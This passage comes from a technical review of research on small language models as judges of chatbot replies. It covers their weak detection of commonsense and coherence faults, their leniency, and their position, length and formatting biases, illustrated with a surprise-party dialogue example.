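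To remove this effect, the researchers compared right and wrong answers to the same question. For Claude Sonnet, a larger Anthropic model that served as the main judge, the AUC on factual questions fell from 0.86 to 0.74. They could not correct the small judges' figures because they had not kept the detailed scores. In their main analysis, the correction lowered the AUC on factual questions by 0.12 to 0.19. If the small judges' figures would fall by the same amount, their true values are roughly between 0.5 and 0.65, well below those in the table.

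The formal test of the upper limit used only the two Claude judges, and the limit held in four cases out of five. The exception was Haiku on GPQA. It answered 54% of the questions correctly, which gives a limit of 0.69, but its AUC was 0.79. This is odd because Haiku was judging its own answers, which ought to make shared mistakes more common. Chen and colleagues suggest two explanations. Each GPQA question had only one answer, so they could not correct for difficulty. Haiku may also be more competent when it has reasoning to read than when it answers from scratch. By the formula, its competence while judging would have to be about 69% to account for the whole excess.

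Published test scores are a poor substitute for measuring a judge's competence directly. Sonnet's accuracy on GPQA was 84% if the researchers ignored questions it failed to finish, and 63% if they counted those as wrong. On a newer set of similar questions, which Sonnet was less likely to have seen in training, its accuracy was 55%. Only the lower figures are much use for estimating how well it could judge.

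These results come from offline tests, in which the judges only scored recorded answers. The researchers also ran a smaller experiment in which judges decided which changes to accept.

### Right answers are easier to judge

Chen's theory implies that a judge should do well on exactly those questions it can answer. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this question by question, with 11 judges and 21 tasks. Three weaker models, two with 8B parameters and one with 70B, answered the questions. Each judge judged whether those answers were correct and also answered the same questions itself.

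At first, the results appear to support the theory strongly. As a judge on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test of college-level knowledge, Gemma 3 4B had an F1 score of 86.4% on questions it could answer and 54.9% on questions it couldn't. F1 is twice the number of right answers the judge approves, divided by the sum of the number of answers it approves and the number that are right. It reaches 100% only if the judge approves every right answer and no wrong ones.

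However, F1 also depends on how many of the judged answers are right. Suppose a judge approves 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, whether or not it can answer the question itself. Among 100 questions it can answer, 80 of the other model's answers are right. The judge approves 72 right answers and 10 wrong ones, so its F1 is 144/(82 + 80), or 89%. Among 100 questions it can't answer, which are probably harder, only 30 of the other model's answers are right. The judge approves 27 right answers and 35 wrong ones, so its F1 is 54/(62 + 30), or 59%. The gap is 30 points, about as large as Gemma's, even though the judge's approval rates for right and wrong answers are the same in both groups.

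Lin and colleagues attribute much of the gap to this effect. Judges generally did well on right answers, including answers to questions they couldn't solve themselves. They did worse on wrong answers, even to questions they could solve. Most judges approved answers too often. The share of MMLU-Pro answers that Gemma 3 4B called correct was 17 percentage points higher than the share that were correct.

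Lin's judges mostly miss errors, whereas Chen's theory predicts mostly false alarms. In that theory, a judge approves only answers that match its own, so it would reject many right ones, like the four-option judge that flagged 60% of them. A judge that approves whenever it finds no problem would miss errors as Lin's judges do, and a lack of knowledge would make it too lenient rather than too harsh.

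To remove the effect of right and wrong answers more systematically, the researchers calculated partial correlations. For each question, let G be 1 if the judge can answer it, J be 1 if the judge's verdict is correct, and A be 1 if the judged answer is right, with each variable 0 otherwise. The partial correlation is the correlation between G and J that remains after allowing for the connection of each with A:

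(r_GJ − r_GA × r_JA) / √((1 − r_GA²)(1 − r_JA²))

A value of 0 would mean that knowing the answer made no difference once A was fixed. The main results cover 11 judges on three sets of questions. Of the 33 values, 25 were below 0.3 and none reached 0.5. For Gemma 3 4B on MMLU-Pro, the value was 0.13.

If judges worked exactly as Chen's theory assumes, G and J would match perfectly whenever the judged answer was right, so such low correlations are evidence against taking the theory literally. They do not show that knowledge is irrelevant, because all 11 correlations for MMLU-Pro were positive, and showing judges their own earlier answers raised the correlations by about 0.35 on average. Judges often seem to have the knowledge but not apply it to the answer they are judging.

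Four of the seven datasets concern conversation indirectly. In these, the judge had to say whether another model had correctly identified which of two assistant replies people preferred. Gemma 3 4B's partial correlations on these datasets were between 0.06 and 0.19, so its ability to choose the better reply has little to do with its ability to check another model's choice. These results don't show whether it can judge a reply that depends on commonsense, because the preferences might have rested on style, accuracy or anything else.

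### Solving a problem and then misjudging it

In *S2J*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured how often a judge fails on problems that it can solve. They gave each model a problem and two answers and asked which answer was better. The problems came from MMLU-Pro, GPQA and the mathematics collection MATH. The researchers also tested the judges with the correct answer in the prompt. The table gives averages over the three sets for four models not specially trained as judges. The last column is the solve-to-judge gap, the share of a model's solved problems that it misjudges.

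| Model | Solves | Judges correctly | Judges correctly with the answer supplied | Solve-to-judge gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.3% | 60.0% | 82.6% | 37.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 69.6% | 64.2% | 82.9% | 30.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.5% | 66.7% | 94.5% | 29.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 81.5% | 79.4% | 94.4% | 16.0% |

Better solvers were generally better judges, although the 7B DeepSeek model solved more problems than Qwen2.5-32B and judged slightly worse. Every model judged much better when it had the correct answer. Sun and colleagues conclude that solving ability limits judging ability. With the answer available, only the 32B models reached about 95% accuracy, although the paper describes judging accuracy in general as converging at that level. Qwen2.5-7B still chose the wrong answer about one time in six, so a lack of knowledge can't be its only problem.

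The solve-to-judge gap of 37.3% is large, given that a judge choosing between the two answers at random would have a gap of 50%. On GPQA, Qwen2.5-7B's gap was 44.5%, so even when it could solve a problem, it judged little better than chance. Its accuracy on problems it could not solve can be calculated from the published totals. On MMLU-Pro, it judged about 66% of pairs correctly when it could solve the problem and 57% when it couldn't. On MATH, the figures were 66% and 68%, so being able to solve the problem made no visible difference. Like Lin's partial correlations, these results suggest that knowing a particular answer has only a modest effect on a small judge's verdict.

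In one of the paper's examples, the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the task is to find a point on y = f(x) and add its coordinates. Substituting x = 4 gives f(8) = 2, so the point is (8, 2) and the sum is 10. Qwen2.5-7B solved this correctly on its own. As a judge, however, it credited an answer of 4 with proper reasoning and marked down the answer of 10 on the grounds that (8, 2) did not follow from the steps.

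Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to models solving problems less well when they judge than when they answer. A judge may comment on each answer's steps without working through the problem, so the researchers propose training it to solve the problem first. Even a high, stable score on PIQA or SocialIQA therefore does not guarantee that a model will apply the commonsense it measures when judging a reply. Qwen2.5-7B might answer, when asked directly, that a guest of honour must not hear about a surprise party, and still approve B's offer to ask Dana about the cake.

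### Is checking easier than solving?

An obvious objection to Chen's theory is that checking an answer can take much less ability than finding one. Few people can quickly find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. If judging dialogue were like this, a model with poor commonsense could still judge replies well. Chen and colleagues accept that their theory underestimates judges in such cases, and restrict it to tasks without easy checks, outside evidence or a detailed scoring guide.

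*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared solving and checking in models from 0.5B to 72B parameters on nine benchmarks, including CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Relative to how often the models could solve the problems, they were better at checking Sudoku puzzles, logic puzzles and mathematics than at checking commonsense, factual and science questions. A judge can check a completed Sudoku row by row, without the search needed to fill it in. To check whether "a bookshelf" is where people usually keep novels, it needs much the same knowledge as it would to answer the question.

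That is the most direct evidence here on commonsense, and it supports Chen's theory. But Lu and colleagues compared averages for whole benchmarks, so their results don't show whether a judge fails on the same commonsense questions it gets wrong when answering. Their claim that checking takes the same knowledge is also an interpretation of the pattern, which they did not test separately.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, studied what judges write before giving a verdict. Their 15 judges, most of them open models from 2B to 72B, often wrote their own solution and compared it with the answer, as Chen's theory assumes. When a judge rejected a correct answer to a hard problem, its own working contained a mistake 39.1% of the time. The other rejections must have had a different cause, or one that the researchers' method did not detect.

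Judges approved right answers more often as problems became easier, but their ability to catch wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty. It depended more on which model had made the error. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Weaker models often contradict themselves or make other surface mistakes, which a judge can see without solving the problem. Stronger models tend to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

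So a judge with weak commonsense may still be useful for replies that are obviously broken. It can reject a reply that contradicts itself or uses the wrong name without understanding much about surprise parties. B's reply about the cake has no such flaw. To check it, a judge has to infer that Dana would learn about the party, which a small model might miss. The judge's job is easier than B's in one respect, because it doesn't have to think of a good reply, but it still has to make that inference.

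Reading the reply could still help, because a model that would not have thought of the danger by itself might notice it on seeing the words "I'll ask Dana". The same advantage may have helped Haiku on GPQA. But B's cheerful confidence might also lead the judge to accept the plan, just as judges copy mistakes from the mathematics answers they read.

### From single answers to dialogue

Chen and colleagues tested only tasks with a single correct answer and leave open dialogue to future work. A line of conversation can have many good replies, so the number of possible answers, k, has no clear meaning in dialogue.

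One way to adapt the theory is to apply it to the inference instead of the reply. "Will Dana find out about the party?" has a yes-or-no answer, even though there are countless good replies to A. If the quality of a reply depends entirely on that answer, and the judge always judges the reply by its own answer, then k is 2 and the AUC equals the judge's competence at the inference. A judge that gets 60% of such inferences right would have an AUC of 0.6.

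Both conditions are doubtful. Lin's and Sun's results suggest that small judges often fail to use what they know, which would lower the AUC. A judge that approves replies by default would also make different mistakes from one that guesses. If it notices the problem in 60% of faulty replies and never rejects a sound one, its recall on errors is 60%, its false alarm rate is zero, and its AUC is 0.8. The two judges are equally good at inferring that Dana will find out, but the one that guesses also rejects 40% of good replies.

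A direct test would ask a small judge about an inference, have it score sound and faulty replies that depend on that inference, and repeat this over many such pairs. A brief search found no study that does this item by item for commonsense. The evidence that a missed inference leads to a bad verdict on a dialogue reply is therefore indirect. It comes from other kinds of question, where the connection is clear across whole sets of questions but weak for individual ones.

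## Which faults do small judges miss in real dialogue?

Small judges mostly miss faults that depend on what a reply means in context. They notice typos and garbled text, but they often give good scores to replies that contradict an earlier turn, defy common sense or fail to engage with the other person. The most detailed evidence comes from *Soda-Eval*, the 2024 study that supplied the haircut example. The models it tested are now old, but later tests have found much the same weakness, even in far larger judges.

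### How often chatbots make these errors

Mendonça and colleagues read 100 dialogues from Soda, a collection of 1.5 million written by GPT-3.5. They found no fault in 71%. Coherence faults appeared in 14%, commonsense faults in 12% and needless repetition in 8%. They put fluency faults at 0%, having found only one small typo. Checking only for bad grammar and irrelevant replies would have revealed almost no faults.

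Older chatbots did worse. In *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2022) collected 400 conversations between students and four chatbots chosen in October 2021. In their method, ABC-Eval, annotators mark whether each chatbot turn shows any of 16 behaviours. One is commonsense contradiction, where a reply misunderstands or contradicts common knowledge. To label this behaviour, annotators first had to practise on three conversations and make mistakes on fewer than three turns of the last one.

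Mendonça found commonsense faults in 28% of the ABC-Eval sample and 12% of the Soda sample. However, the 28% includes wrong facts, such as a false date, which have more to do with encyclopaedic knowledge than commonsense. Petrak, Tran and Gurevych (2025), in *Towards Automated Error Discovery*, used 394 faulty replies from ABC-Eval, of which 72 had a commonsense contradiction and 34 had a wrong fact. If that ratio holds for the whole set, the rate for ABC-Eval's older chatbots would be about 19% without wrong facts.

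The rate of commonsense faults may have fallen further since. *MEDAL* (Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso, 2025) generated about 36,000 conversations in six languages between eight open chatbots (3B to 72B parameters) and language models playing the user. The commercial model GPT-4.1 graded them and found commonsense faults in fewer than 5% of conversations in every language except German. The three rates come from different graders and different kinds of conversation, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

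### GPT-4 as the answer key

Reading dialogues by hand is slow, so Mendonça and colleagues had GPT-4 grade 122,648 replies from 10,000 Soda dialogues. They chose long dialogues because they expected these to contain more contradictions. For each reply, GPT-4 listed any faults, explained them, and then gave a score from 1 to 5. It found no fault in 74.6% of replies. Coherence faults were the most common (6.9%), followed by engagement faults (6.5%), mostly unhelpful or bland replies such as "sure". Most faults in replies that scored 1 or 2 were in coherence or commonsense, so a judge that misses one of these and gives full marks is often wrong by three or four points.

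To test GPT-4's labels, the researchers had three people check each of 200 replies. On average, the checkers accepted 86% of GPT-4's decisions. Their agreement with one another, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.359, partly because they rejected so few decisions. Kappa is (p − q)/(1 − q), where p is how often two people agree and q is how often they would agree by chance. Two people who each accept 86% of decisions at random would agree about 76% of the time, so a kappa of 0.359 corresponds to roughly 85% agreement.

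GPT-4 was less reliable on commonsense than these averages suggest. A majority of checkers accepted 73% of its commonsense labels and 77% of its coherence labels, but all of its fluency labels. Nearly all the rejected decisions were false alarms. A small judge that agreed perfectly with people would therefore seem to miss about a quarter of the commonsense faults GPT-4 labelled. This estimate is rough because only about 16 of the 200 replies had a commonsense label.

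People may miss faults too. In a second check, five annotators scored 100 replies, and their average scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with GPT-4's. The researchers then showed them the faults GPT-4 had found, but not its scores, and let them revise their own scores. The correlation rose to 0.82, mostly because annotators lowered their scores. They may have overlooked real faults the first time, or they may have deferred to GPT-4.

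### Prompted and fine-tuned judges

The researchers next tested six small models, with GPT-3.5-Turbo for comparison, as reference-free judges of 12,237 held-out replies. They first gave each model instructions alone or with up to five examples, and reported its best result. They then trained the six small models further (fine-tuning) on about 86,000 of GPT-4's assessments. The table gives the rank correlation between each model's scores and GPT-4's.

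| Judge | Parameters | Prompted | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 | 0.5B | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| Qwen1.5 | 1.8B | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Flan-T5-xl | 3B | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8B | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Qwen1.5 | 4B | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3 | 8B | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | not published | 0.30 | – |

Larger Qwen models agreed more closely with GPT-4, but Phi-3-mini did as well as Llama 3 with less than half the parameters. Both matched GPT-3.5-Turbo, which many researchers then used as a judge. Mendonça and colleagues think Phi-3's advantage over other models of its size comes from better instruction data. Even a correlation of 0.30 is weak compared with the 0.73 between GPT-4 and people.

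Fine-tuning improved every model's agreement with GPT-4. Afterwards, even the 0.5B Qwen agreed with GPT-4 more closely than Llama 3 had before fine-tuning. But GPT-4 supplied both the training scores and the test scores, so a model could improve by learning GPT-4's scoring patterns, such as how low to score a bland reply, without getting better at detecting faults.

Fine-tuning helped much less on FED and DSTC10, two older collections rated by people, than on *Soda-Eval*, where the same models' correlations rose by between 0.22 and 0.30. On FED, Phi-3-mini's correlation with human ratings rose from 0.45 to 0.49 and the 4B Qwen's from 0.32 to 0.38, but Llama 3's fell from 0.50 to 0.45. On DSTC10, all three rose, by between 0.02 and 0.07. Much of the improvement on *Soda-Eval* therefore seems to be specific to GPT-4's scores or to Soda's dialogues. It's also possible that the judges got better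 at noticing subtle faults, but that this made little difference on FED and DSTC10 because the replies there come from older chatbots with more obvious problems.

### Few false alarms, many missed faults

A correlation doesn't show which faults a judge misses, so the researchers also read the judges' explanations for the 200 replies that people had checked. They counted an explanation as valid if it was fluent and mentioned every fault in the reply. The three prompted small judges they checked (Phi-3-mini, the 4B Qwen and Llama 3) gave valid explanations for only 27 to 29% of faulty replies, and the fine-tuned versions did so for 40 to 49%.

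When the researchers ignored engagement faults, which are largely a matter of taste, the figures rose to 62 to 64% for prompted judges and 68 to 77% for fine-tuned ones. The rise was probably this large because replies whose only fault was poor engagement now counted as sound, so judges that had found no fault in them were marked correct. The judges therefore probably did worse on coherence and commonsense faults than these figures suggest.

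Mendonça and colleagues summarise the pattern as high precision with low recall: when the judges flagged a fault, they were usually right, but they missed many coherence, commonsense and engagement faults. They mostly caught fluency faults and stray stage directions, which are visible in the wording. All the judges were good at recognising sound replies.

For example, suppose 250 of 1,000 replies are faulty, about the share in *Soda-Eval*, and a judge flags 75 of them along with 8 sound replies. Its recall on errors is 30% and its precision is 90% (75/83). Its false alarm rate is 1.1% (8/750), which together with the recall gives an AUC of about 0.64.

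The same judge has lower precision when faults are rarer. If only 50 of the 1,000 replies are faulty, the judge catches 15 and wrongly flags about 10, so its precision is 60%. A developer who measures precision on a collection full of faults should expect a lower figure on a good chatbot's replies.

The pattern resembles the leniency that Lin found in judges of single answers, and not the many false alarms that Chen's theory predicts.

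The evidence on commonsense is limited because few of the 200 replies had a commonsense label. The true recall could also be lower than it appears, since a fault that neither GPT-4 nor the small judge flagged doesn't count as a miss.

### The surprise party, scored

Suppose a judge of this kind reads A's plan for Dana's surprise party and B's offer to ask Dana about the cake. It might explain that B is enthusiastic and offers practical help, and give the reply 5 out of 5. The explanation is accurate but leaves out that Dana would learn about the party. With that included, the judge would probably have given a 2, the score GPT-4 gave the hair stylist.

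Suppose there are 100 dialogues like this, each with a faulty reply and a sound version in which B asks someone else. The judge gives every sound reply a 5. It notices the fault in 30 of the faulty replies and gives them a 2, but gives the other 70 a 5. In a random pair of one sound and one faulty reply, the sound reply scores higher 30% of the time and ties 70% of the time. Ties count as half, so the AUC is 0.30 + 0.35, or 0.65. The average score is 5 for sound replies and 4.1 for faulty ones, so the judge responds to the fault on average, even though it misses most cases.

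A developer who checked only the replies this judge scored low would find all 30 scores justified and might conclude that the judge was reliable. Its 70 mistakes are among the replies it gave full marks, which people have less reason to check. In *Soda-Eval*, about 81% of replies got a high score, so looking for missed faults among them would mean rereading most of the collection.

### Finding the phrase that doesn't fit

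A judge might miss a commonsense fault because it lacks the knowledge, or because nothing prompts it to use the knowledge it has. *CORECODE* (Shi, You and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 19,700 Chinese dialogues, offers a way to compare the two. Annotators picked phrases that depended on commonsense and wrote two replacements for each that would make no sense in the dialogue, one of which changed only a word or two. In an invented example, someone going out in the snow puts on "warm boots", and the annotator changes this to "warm sandals".

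In one test, the researchers removed the original phrase and asked each model to choose between it and the two replacements. Guessing would be correct 33% of the time. ChatGLM2, with 6B parameters, chose correctly 82% of the time, and ChatGPT 90%. Other models with 6B to 7B parameters scored between 39% and 79%, except for one without instruction training, which did no better than guessing.

In another test, the dialogue contained one of the senseless phrases, and the model had to find it. Answers were scored by F1, which here measures word overlap with the right phrase on a scale from 0 to 1. The best open model, a 7.1B version of BLOOMZ, scored 0.047, and ChatGPT scored 0.104. ChatGLM2 scored 0.029, even though it had usually identified which phrase belonged. ChatGPT found the exact phrase 2% of the time, and the other models at most 1%.

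Long answers lower F1, but probably not enough to explain such low figures. If the right phrase has four words and the model quotes it in a 30-word answer, precision is 4/30 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.24. Most answers must have left the phrase out. The model also has to search a dialogue averaging about 500 tokens, which is far more text than three options.

A dialogue judge's task falls between the two tests. The judge gets a specific reply to examine, so it doesn't have to search the whole conversation, but it gets no sensible alternative to compare with that reply. A model that could easily choose between asking Dana and asking her sister may still miss the fault in "I'll ask Dana" when given only that reply.

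Fine-tuning two of the models on up to 10,000 examples greatly improved their ability to find the phrase. But the knowledge they gained in other *CORECODE* tests was fragile; accuracy fell sharply when the researchers changed the labels on multiple-choice options from a, b and c to 1, 2 and 3. All the models date from 2023 or earlier, so the scores themselves are a poor guide to current models.

### Judging whole conversations at DSTC12

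The DSTC12 competition tested small judges on 120 real conversations with chatbots. Students talked to one of six chatbots for about 15 turns, on topics such as finding an apartment or asking for help with late homework, and then filled in a survey.

The organisers' 8B Llama 3 judge had the winning average correlation, 0.168, but its results varied widely across the ten qualities. Mendonça and colleagues report that its correlation with the students' ratings was 0.39 for avoiding repetition, 0.38 for overall quality, and 0.23 for both relevance and curiosity. For the other six, including empathy, trust and skill, it was between −0.11 and 0.10. The average counts negative correlations as positive, and would be about 0.12 if they kept their sign. A judge can again see repetition in the wording, whereas trust depends on what the person thought of the conversation.

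The ratings themselves partly explain the low correlation. Elizabeth and colleagues, who entered the competition, point out that only one person rated each conversation. A single person's rating is a noisy measure of quality, which limits how highly any judge can correlate with it. If two people's ratings of the same conversations correlate at 0.4, a judge that perfectly matched the average opinion of many people would correlate with one person's ratings at only √0.4, or about 0.63. Noise of that size couldn't by itself lower a good judge's correlation to 0.168.

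Elizabeth and colleagues also found that the scales had changed. Curiosity, for instance, was scored from 0 to 100 in the practice data and from 1 to 10 in the test data. This could have hurt entries that learned from the practice scores, but not the Llama judge, which used only a prompt.

Commonsense was not one of the ten qualities, so we can't tell from the competition how well small judges notice commonsense faults. A reply like B's could have lowered a student's rating for relevance, capability or overall quality, or made no difference.

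One result does show that the judges and the students disagreed systematically. Every automatic measure in the competition favoured the Mistral chatbot, but the students ranked it much lower. The organisers call this strange and do not explain it. The judges could have missed fluent replies that made no sense, or they could have favoured long replies.

### What newer judges miss

The *Soda-Eval* figures have dated because GPT-3.5-Turbo is no longer a useful standard for judges, and current chatbots probably make fewer commonsense errors than the one that wrote Soda. However, the missed faults are not limited to 2024 models.

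Petrak and colleagues tested Phi-4-mini (3.8B), a successor to Phi-3-mini, on replies from *Soda-Eval* and ABC-Eval. Every reply contained a fault, and the model had to choose its type from a list of nine. On *Soda-Eval*, its accuracy ranged from 2 to 16% depending on the group of faults, while guessing gave 9 to 17%. GPT-4o, a much larger model, ranged from 0 to 33%.

Fine-tuning raised Phi-4-mini's accuracy to 26–30% on fault types in its training data, but only to 11–15% on other types. The model apparently still tended to approve replies after training on thousands of faulty ones. It often answered "No Error Found", although no training example had that label and the prompt specified that there was an error to identify.

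These scores understate how often Phi-4-mini detects that something is wrong, because naming a fault is harder than noticing it. A judge could explain exactly how B would spoil the party and still get no credit if it called the fault "coherence". GPT-4o made similar errors on ABC-Eval, where it often labelled commonsense contradictions as uninterpretable replies. Petrak and colleagues also did not tune their prompt for Phi-4-mini.

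Some of the labels are questionable too. Petrak and colleagues found that *Soda-Eval* often labels a reply incoherent when a user mentions feeling unwell and the chatbot suggests seeing a doctor, because the user didn't ask for advice. Most people would call the suggestion sensible. Both models' explanations contradicted such labels, so some of the "No Error Found" answers may have been right.

*MEDAL* shows that larger judges have similar trouble. Ten professional annotators checked its test set of 600 conversations, 100 in each of six languages, for eight kinds of fault. The judges included GPT-5, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, and the smallest with a published size has 80B parameters. The judges were about as good as people at recognising conversations without a given fault. But at detecting a lack of commonsense or a lack of empathy, even the best judges had an F1 below 0.4. People did better than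 the best judge on every kind of fault except uninterpretable replies.

An F1 of 0.4 could mean 60% precision with 30% recall, or the reverse. Mendonça and colleagues describe the judges' precision in *MEDAL* as middling, so the high precision in *Soda-Eval* does not hold generally. The *MEDAL* judges had to say whether each kind of fault occurred anywhere in the conversation, and a checklist of faults may lead a judge to report some that aren't there. Rarer faults would also lower precision, as in the example of 50 faulty replies among 1,000.

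The selection of conversations may make the judges look more accurate than they are, because GPT-4.1 picked out the faulty ones, and faults it could detect are probably easier for other models too. *MEDAL* did not test small judges, but they would presumably do no better than these large ones on the same conversations.

Most of the judges in *MEDAL*, except OpenAI's models, did better when they reasoned before answering, mainly because they caught more faults. The improvement was largest for subtle faults such as commonsense errors. Small judges may benefit too. In the comparison by Laddha and colleagues, reasoning improved judging on general tasks by up to 23%, although on mathematics most judges did as well or better without it.

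That comparison also gives a reason not to choose a dialogue judge by how well it checks single answers. The 14B model Phi-4 was the best at judging whether answers were right or wrong, but it came only ninth on the multi-turn MT-Bench.

Small judges can still be useful for narrower questions about a reply. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) compared judges on everyday conversations from the DailyDialog dataset. Qwen2.5-3B's scores correlated above 0.5 with those of Claude Opus 4.5, a large commercial model, on how similar a reply was in meaning and how complete its information was. Claude's scores on those two qualities also correlated above 0.5 with people's. On intention and style, Claude's correlation with people's scores was only about 0.35, in a sample of 50.

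None of these dialogue tests used current small models such as Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 as judges. Their verdicts may well match people's more closely than those of Phi-3-mini or Llama 3 did. It is less certain that they catch more commonsense faults, because commonsense scores barely improved between Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, while mathematics scores rose sharply.

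## Is weak commonsense the cause, or something else about small judges?

Weak commonsense probably causes some of the bad verdicts, but small judges have other weaknesses that would lead to the same verdicts. Suppose a judge prefers B's offer to ask Dana about the cake over an offer to ask her sister. It may have failed to infer that Dana would learn about the party if B asked her. It may also have made that inference but not used it, misapplied its instructions, or favoured the reply that came first or sounded more cheerful. The verdict alone doesn't show which of these happened.

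### Verdicts that change with the order

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 judges on 2,205 pairs of chatbot answers in seven languages, showing each pair in both orders. Qwen2.5-7B chose whichever answer came first both times in 46% of comparisons and kept its verdict in only 31%. Llama 3.1 8B chose the first answer both times in 34% and kept its verdict in 44%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large commercial model, chose the first answer both times in 2% and kept its verdict in 87%.

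In *BabelJudge*, KC (2026) tested a compressed version of the same 7B Qwen model on pairs of answers where the better one was known. KC took ten good answers in each of four languages and damaged each in ten ways, such as by shuffling its sentences or changing its numbers. In English, the judge preferred the undamaged answer 81.5% of the time, but its verdict stayed the same when the order of the two answers was swapped for only 63% of pairs. In Swahili, the figures were 66% and 48%.

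With 100 English pairs and two verdicts on each, 81.5% accuracy means 37 wrong verdicts, and 63% consistency means 37 pairs whose verdict changed with the order of the replies. If there were no ties, each of those pairs had exactly one wrong verdict, so they account for all the errors, and the judge never got an English pair wrong in both orders. Position bias may therefore come partly from an inability to tell which reply is better, because a judge that finds no difference between two replies must still choose one.

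An average can hide the problem. KC's figures imply that the judge chose whichever answer came first in 22 of the 37 changed pairs and whichever came second in the other 15. These mostly cancel out, so the average preference for the first position was only 7 percentage points.

### A score below one half

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared Qwen3 judges of different sizes on four sets of human-labelled answers. On LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs in which the worse answer has some superficial appeal, the 1.7B judge scored 0.463, the 4B judge 0.617 and the 32B judge 0.678. On PandaLM, a broad set of ordinary comparisons, the largest judge did no better than the smallest.

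| Set | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B | Best judge tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (misleading pairs) | 0.463 | 0.678 | 0.900 |
| PandaLM (ordinary pairs) | 0.779 | 0.769 | 0.857 |
| Chatbot Arena (users' votes) | 0.625 | 0.688 | 0.742 |
| Judge's Verdict (three-level labels on single answers) | 0.595 | 0.530 | 0.680 |

The 1.7B judge scored 0.463, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.416 to 0.511. The interval includes 0.5, so the judge may have been guessing. If its true score is below 0.5, however, a lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because guessing would be right half the time. In that case, something about the wrong answers must make the judge more likely to choose them.

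A preference for one position wouldn't explain a score of 0.463 either. The 1.7B judge changed 32% of its LLMBar verdicts when the order of the answers was reversed. If the better answer comes first half the time, verdicts that follow the order are right half the time, so the other 68% must have been right only about 45% of the time.

A judge can also score near 0.5 despite having some real ability. Suppose it recognizes and rejects the misleading answer in 20% of pairs but chooses that answer in two-thirds of the rest. It will be right in 0.20 + 0.80 × 1/3, or about 47%, of pairs. The PandaLM result, by contrast, probably overstates the judge's ability. In ordinary comparisons, the answer that looks better usually is better, so a 1.7B judge can do well by going on appearances. Yang and colleagues also scored only the verdicts that their software could read, which may have left the smallest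 judge with an easier set of pairs.

LLMBar tests whether answers follow instructions, not whether they make sense, so these results provide little direct evidence about commonsense. But they show that a small judge can do well on ordinary pairs and fail when an answer's appearance is misleading, as with B's reply about the cake.

Larger judges were more stable. Four MiniMax models changed between 12% and 15% of their verdicts when the order of the answers was reversed. Across the eight judges in the main comparison, those that were more accurate on LLMBar tended to change a smaller share of their verdicts (correlation −0.957). This fits the idea that order matters most when a judge can't tell which answer is better, but it also fits the idea that a preference for one position is the main cause of the errors.

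### Length and formatting

The same 1.7B judge was easily swayed by length. When Yang and colleagues added a fixed, harmless padding string to answers, their measure of length bias was 0.547 for this judge and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. But not every small judge prefers padded answers. KC's 7B judge chose an answer padded with repeated sentences only 7.5% of the time in English, though 25% in Hindi.

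Longer answers are often better, so preferring them isn't always a mistake. In *PRIMEAPE*, people chose the longer answer 60% of the time and the judges 65%. The difference grew to about nine points on overall quality when one answer was at least twice as long as the other.

Formatting can matter more than length or order. In *Judging the Judges* (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*), Soumik (2026) showed five model judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, with headings, bullet points and bold type. The style bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers markdown minus the share in which it prefers prose. It ranged from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while position bias was never above 0.04. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose markdown 57% of the time on average, whereas four of the five model judges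 chose it 73 to 97% of the time.

These results may not apply to small judges. The only open model in the study has 70B parameters, and *PRIMEAPE* shows that position bias is far from negligible at 7B or 8B. Soumik also measures position bias as an average, which would miss changes that cancel out, as they did in KC's test. Chat replies seldom contain headings or bullet points, but a friendly tone might influence a judge of dialogue in the same way. Soumik did not test that.

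### Unreadable verdicts and misapplied instructions

Some small judges score badly partly because software can't find a verdict in their output. Mikhailov and colleagues recovered 73% of the expected verdicts from Qwen2.5-7B, 74% from Llama 3.1 8B and 63% from Phi-4-mini (3.8B), and counted the missing ones as errors. This gave Qwen2.5-7B an accuracy of 32%. Counting only the readable verdicts raises it to about 43%, still far below Gemini 2.5 Pro's 69%, so unreadable output accounts for some of the gap but not most of it.

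When these three judges had to give a reason before each verdict, their share of readable verdicts rose by about 11 points on average, and their average F1 rose by 7 points. Six of the nine other judges did worse when they gave reasons first. If a small judge improves when it reasons first, part of the gain may come from producing verdicts in the right format.

Reading a judge's explanation is a poor way to find out why its verdict was wrong. In a sample of explanations for wrong verdicts in *PRIMEAPE*, readers could identify the judge's verdict from 87% of the explanations and the correct verdict from only 2%, so the explanations mostly defended the wrong choice. A judge that chose a reply because it came first could similarly defend that choice by citing the reply's helpfulness.

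Instructions can also make a judge's verdicts look incompetent. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026), two 27B models rated news summaries. On fluency, both disagreed with experts more than random scores would have. The instructions said summaries should have no formatting problems, and every summary was in lower case, so the judges may have marked them down for the missing capitals.

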